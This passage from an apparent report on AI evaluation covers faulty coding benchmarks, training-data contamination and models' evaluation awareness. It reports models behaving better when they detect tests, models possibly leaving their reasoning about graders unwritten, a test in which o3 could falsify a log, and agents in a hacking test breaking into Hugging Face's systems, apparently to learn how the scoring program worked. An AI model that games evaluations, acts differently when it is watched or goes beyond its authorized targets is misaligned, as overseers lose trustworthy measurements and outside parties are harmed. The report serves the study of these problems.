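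By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. The company audited 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

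- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests would work only if the new code contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the problem description.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't ask for. One description mentioned a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that had dealt with three.
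- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and these are more likely to be unfair. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, which is close to the best score at the time. Bad tests may have accounted for much of the gap between that best score and 100%. OpenAI has an interest in this finding because it sells models that other people judge by this benchmark, but outsiders can check the examples it published.

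The faulty tests break the table's condition that the score reflects success. The audit also found that the test data weren't independent of the model, which breaks the first condition. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI had one model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each of the three could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. In one case Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for, and the software version that had introduced that parameter.

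Unfair tests lower scores, while prior exposure to the solutions raises them, particularly on the unfair problems, where it supplies the missing details. The ranking of models is also doubtful, since some may have seen more of the solutions than others.

Because the first audit examined problems that a model had failed, it was also unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass. A second audit found some in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public problems. OpenAI had recommended in February that developers switch to it, but in July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review counted 200 broken problems and human engineers counted 249. The engineers said the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 problems was tests that checked too little, so incomplete repairs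 could pass.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems were broken, a model could reach only 70% by solving all the sound ones, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests may have been lenient, or the model may have made lucky guesses about what strict tests required or seen the solutions before. In its February audit, OpenAI had found some signs of such exposure, though they were rarer and weaker than in SWE-bench Verified. A score of 80.3% is still evidence that the model is good at programming, but it does not measure the share of real programming jobs that the model can do.

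### Systems that infer they are being tested

Even a flawless set of problems can mislead if a system behaves differently when an input looks like a test. Suppose a model cuts corners in 10% of the tasks that look like real work and in 1% of those that look like tests. If 90% of the problems in a safety test look like tests, the measured rate will be 1.9%. A larger test of the same kind would measure the 1.9% more precisely, but the rate in real work would still be 10%. A model might also behave worse in a test than in real work, because nothing in the test seems to have real consequences.

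Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*, though the term need not imply consciousness. It concerns what this report has called the assumed situation. Researchers have tried to measure it by asking models, reading what they write and examining their internal states.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them directly about each one, for example whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure the model. They then calculated how often each model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where chance is 0.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

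Some of this success could come from how the researchers assembled the collection. Models used tools in 24% of the test records and 44% of the real ones, which were often coding sessions. Using tool use alone to guess that a record was real would score about 0.60. The models did much better, but other differences between the sources may have helped them too.

Li and colleagues found that all the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by any other model, much as the networks in the pneumonia study relied on which hospital an X-ray came from. Among real conversations, which model had written them explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. The effect remained when another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages, so Li and colleagues recommend testing a model on real conversations from its own family.

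The wording of the question also affects the answer. On two benchmarks of practical tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never called a record a test when asked about the motivation behind it, but nearly always did when asked about its origin. Both answers are defensible, because a test can consist of a realistic task. The scores also measure only what models can do when asked. A model that can spot a test may not consider the possibility unprompted, or might hide what it has inferred.

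A model's written reasoning shows what it brings up without being asked. OpenAI and Apollo reported in 2025 that o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether it would behave as its developers intended, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. The share of alignment tests in which it wrote this rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, although that stage included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability. According to a summary of a talk by Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing the awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour rarer. Tests would therefore underestimate how often a model like this misbehaves elsewhere.

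One comparison suggests that incentives affect this reasoning. When the researchers told the model that it was being tested and that a score above a threshold would prevent its release, it wrote more and more about the evaluation during training. When they said that a score below the threshold would prevent its release, this reasoning did not increase significantly. The increase in the first case therefore wasn't simply a reaction to the word "evaluation".

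A drop in a model's written reasoning about graders is hard to interpret. In a test that gave o3 a chance to falsify a log, this reasoning, called metagaming, fell from 54.9% of attempts before safety training to 2.7% in the released version, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to leave its reasoning about graders unwritten.

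The same difficulty affects comparisons between newer models. The share of attempts in which a model writes that it is being tested is

P(infers it) × P(writes it, if it infers it),

ignoring any statements made without such an inference. A figure of 16% could mean that the model noticed 20% of tests and mentioned most of them, or that it noticed 80% and mentioned few. Forkast, a news site, reported that Apollo found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5. The figure then went up again. According to the news site Transformer, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, wrote about being evaluated much more often than Sol, even though it writes down less of its reasoning in general. Apollo concluded that this limited what its own tests of Astra could show.

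Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what models represent with what they write. They built a simple classifier from the internal states of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the classifier separated ordinary conversations from test questions with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of evaluation awareness. How test-like the classifier rated a question barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models it was no better than that of a random direction in the internal state.

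Such a classifier may also pick up differences in style between the two sources of text, and choosing the best of many layers makes the result look better than it is. An intervention gave better evidence that the classifier had captured something relevant. When Heidari's team shifted the internal states of four of the models in the direction the classifier had identified, those models wrote more about being tested, with average increases of between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a three-point scale. The models were small, and almost none of them mentioned testing before the intervention, so larger models may show a closer link between what they represent and what they write. Still, a model's failure to mention testing is poor evidence that it hasn't detected a test. Frequent mentions can also make evaluation harder. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict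 on one commercial model's alignment because the model wrote about being evaluated so often.

### When a test reaches real systems

A system can also make the opposite mistake and treat real events as part of a test, as Gemini seems to have done with genuine search results. This matters more when the system can act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

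If METR is right about the motive, the agents were trying to learn what the grader could observe, but we can't tell from that whether they took Hugging Face's systems to be real. An agent looking for the scoring program might have treated those systems as part of the exercise, as another organization's property, or, if nothing in its task made the difference relevant, as neither.

Written messages could supply only part of the answer. If an agent wrote that its target was simulated, it might have inferred this, or it might have been justifying something it would have done anyway. To distinguish these, researchers could repeat the task on a closed network and vary the signs that the target was real. If the agent stopped when those signs were clear, its assumption about the target mattered, but if it carried on, better signs would not have protected anyone. Researchers could also look for a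 difference in its internal states, with the cautions that apply to Heidari's classifier.

OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The strength of the 0% result depends partly on the number of attempts. For example, no failures in 100 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

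What a 0% score shows also depends on whether Astra recognized the test. A model that stays within its limits whether or not it is being tested would score 0%, but so would one that does so only when it detects an evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges part of this problem. Six days after publishing it, the company added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.
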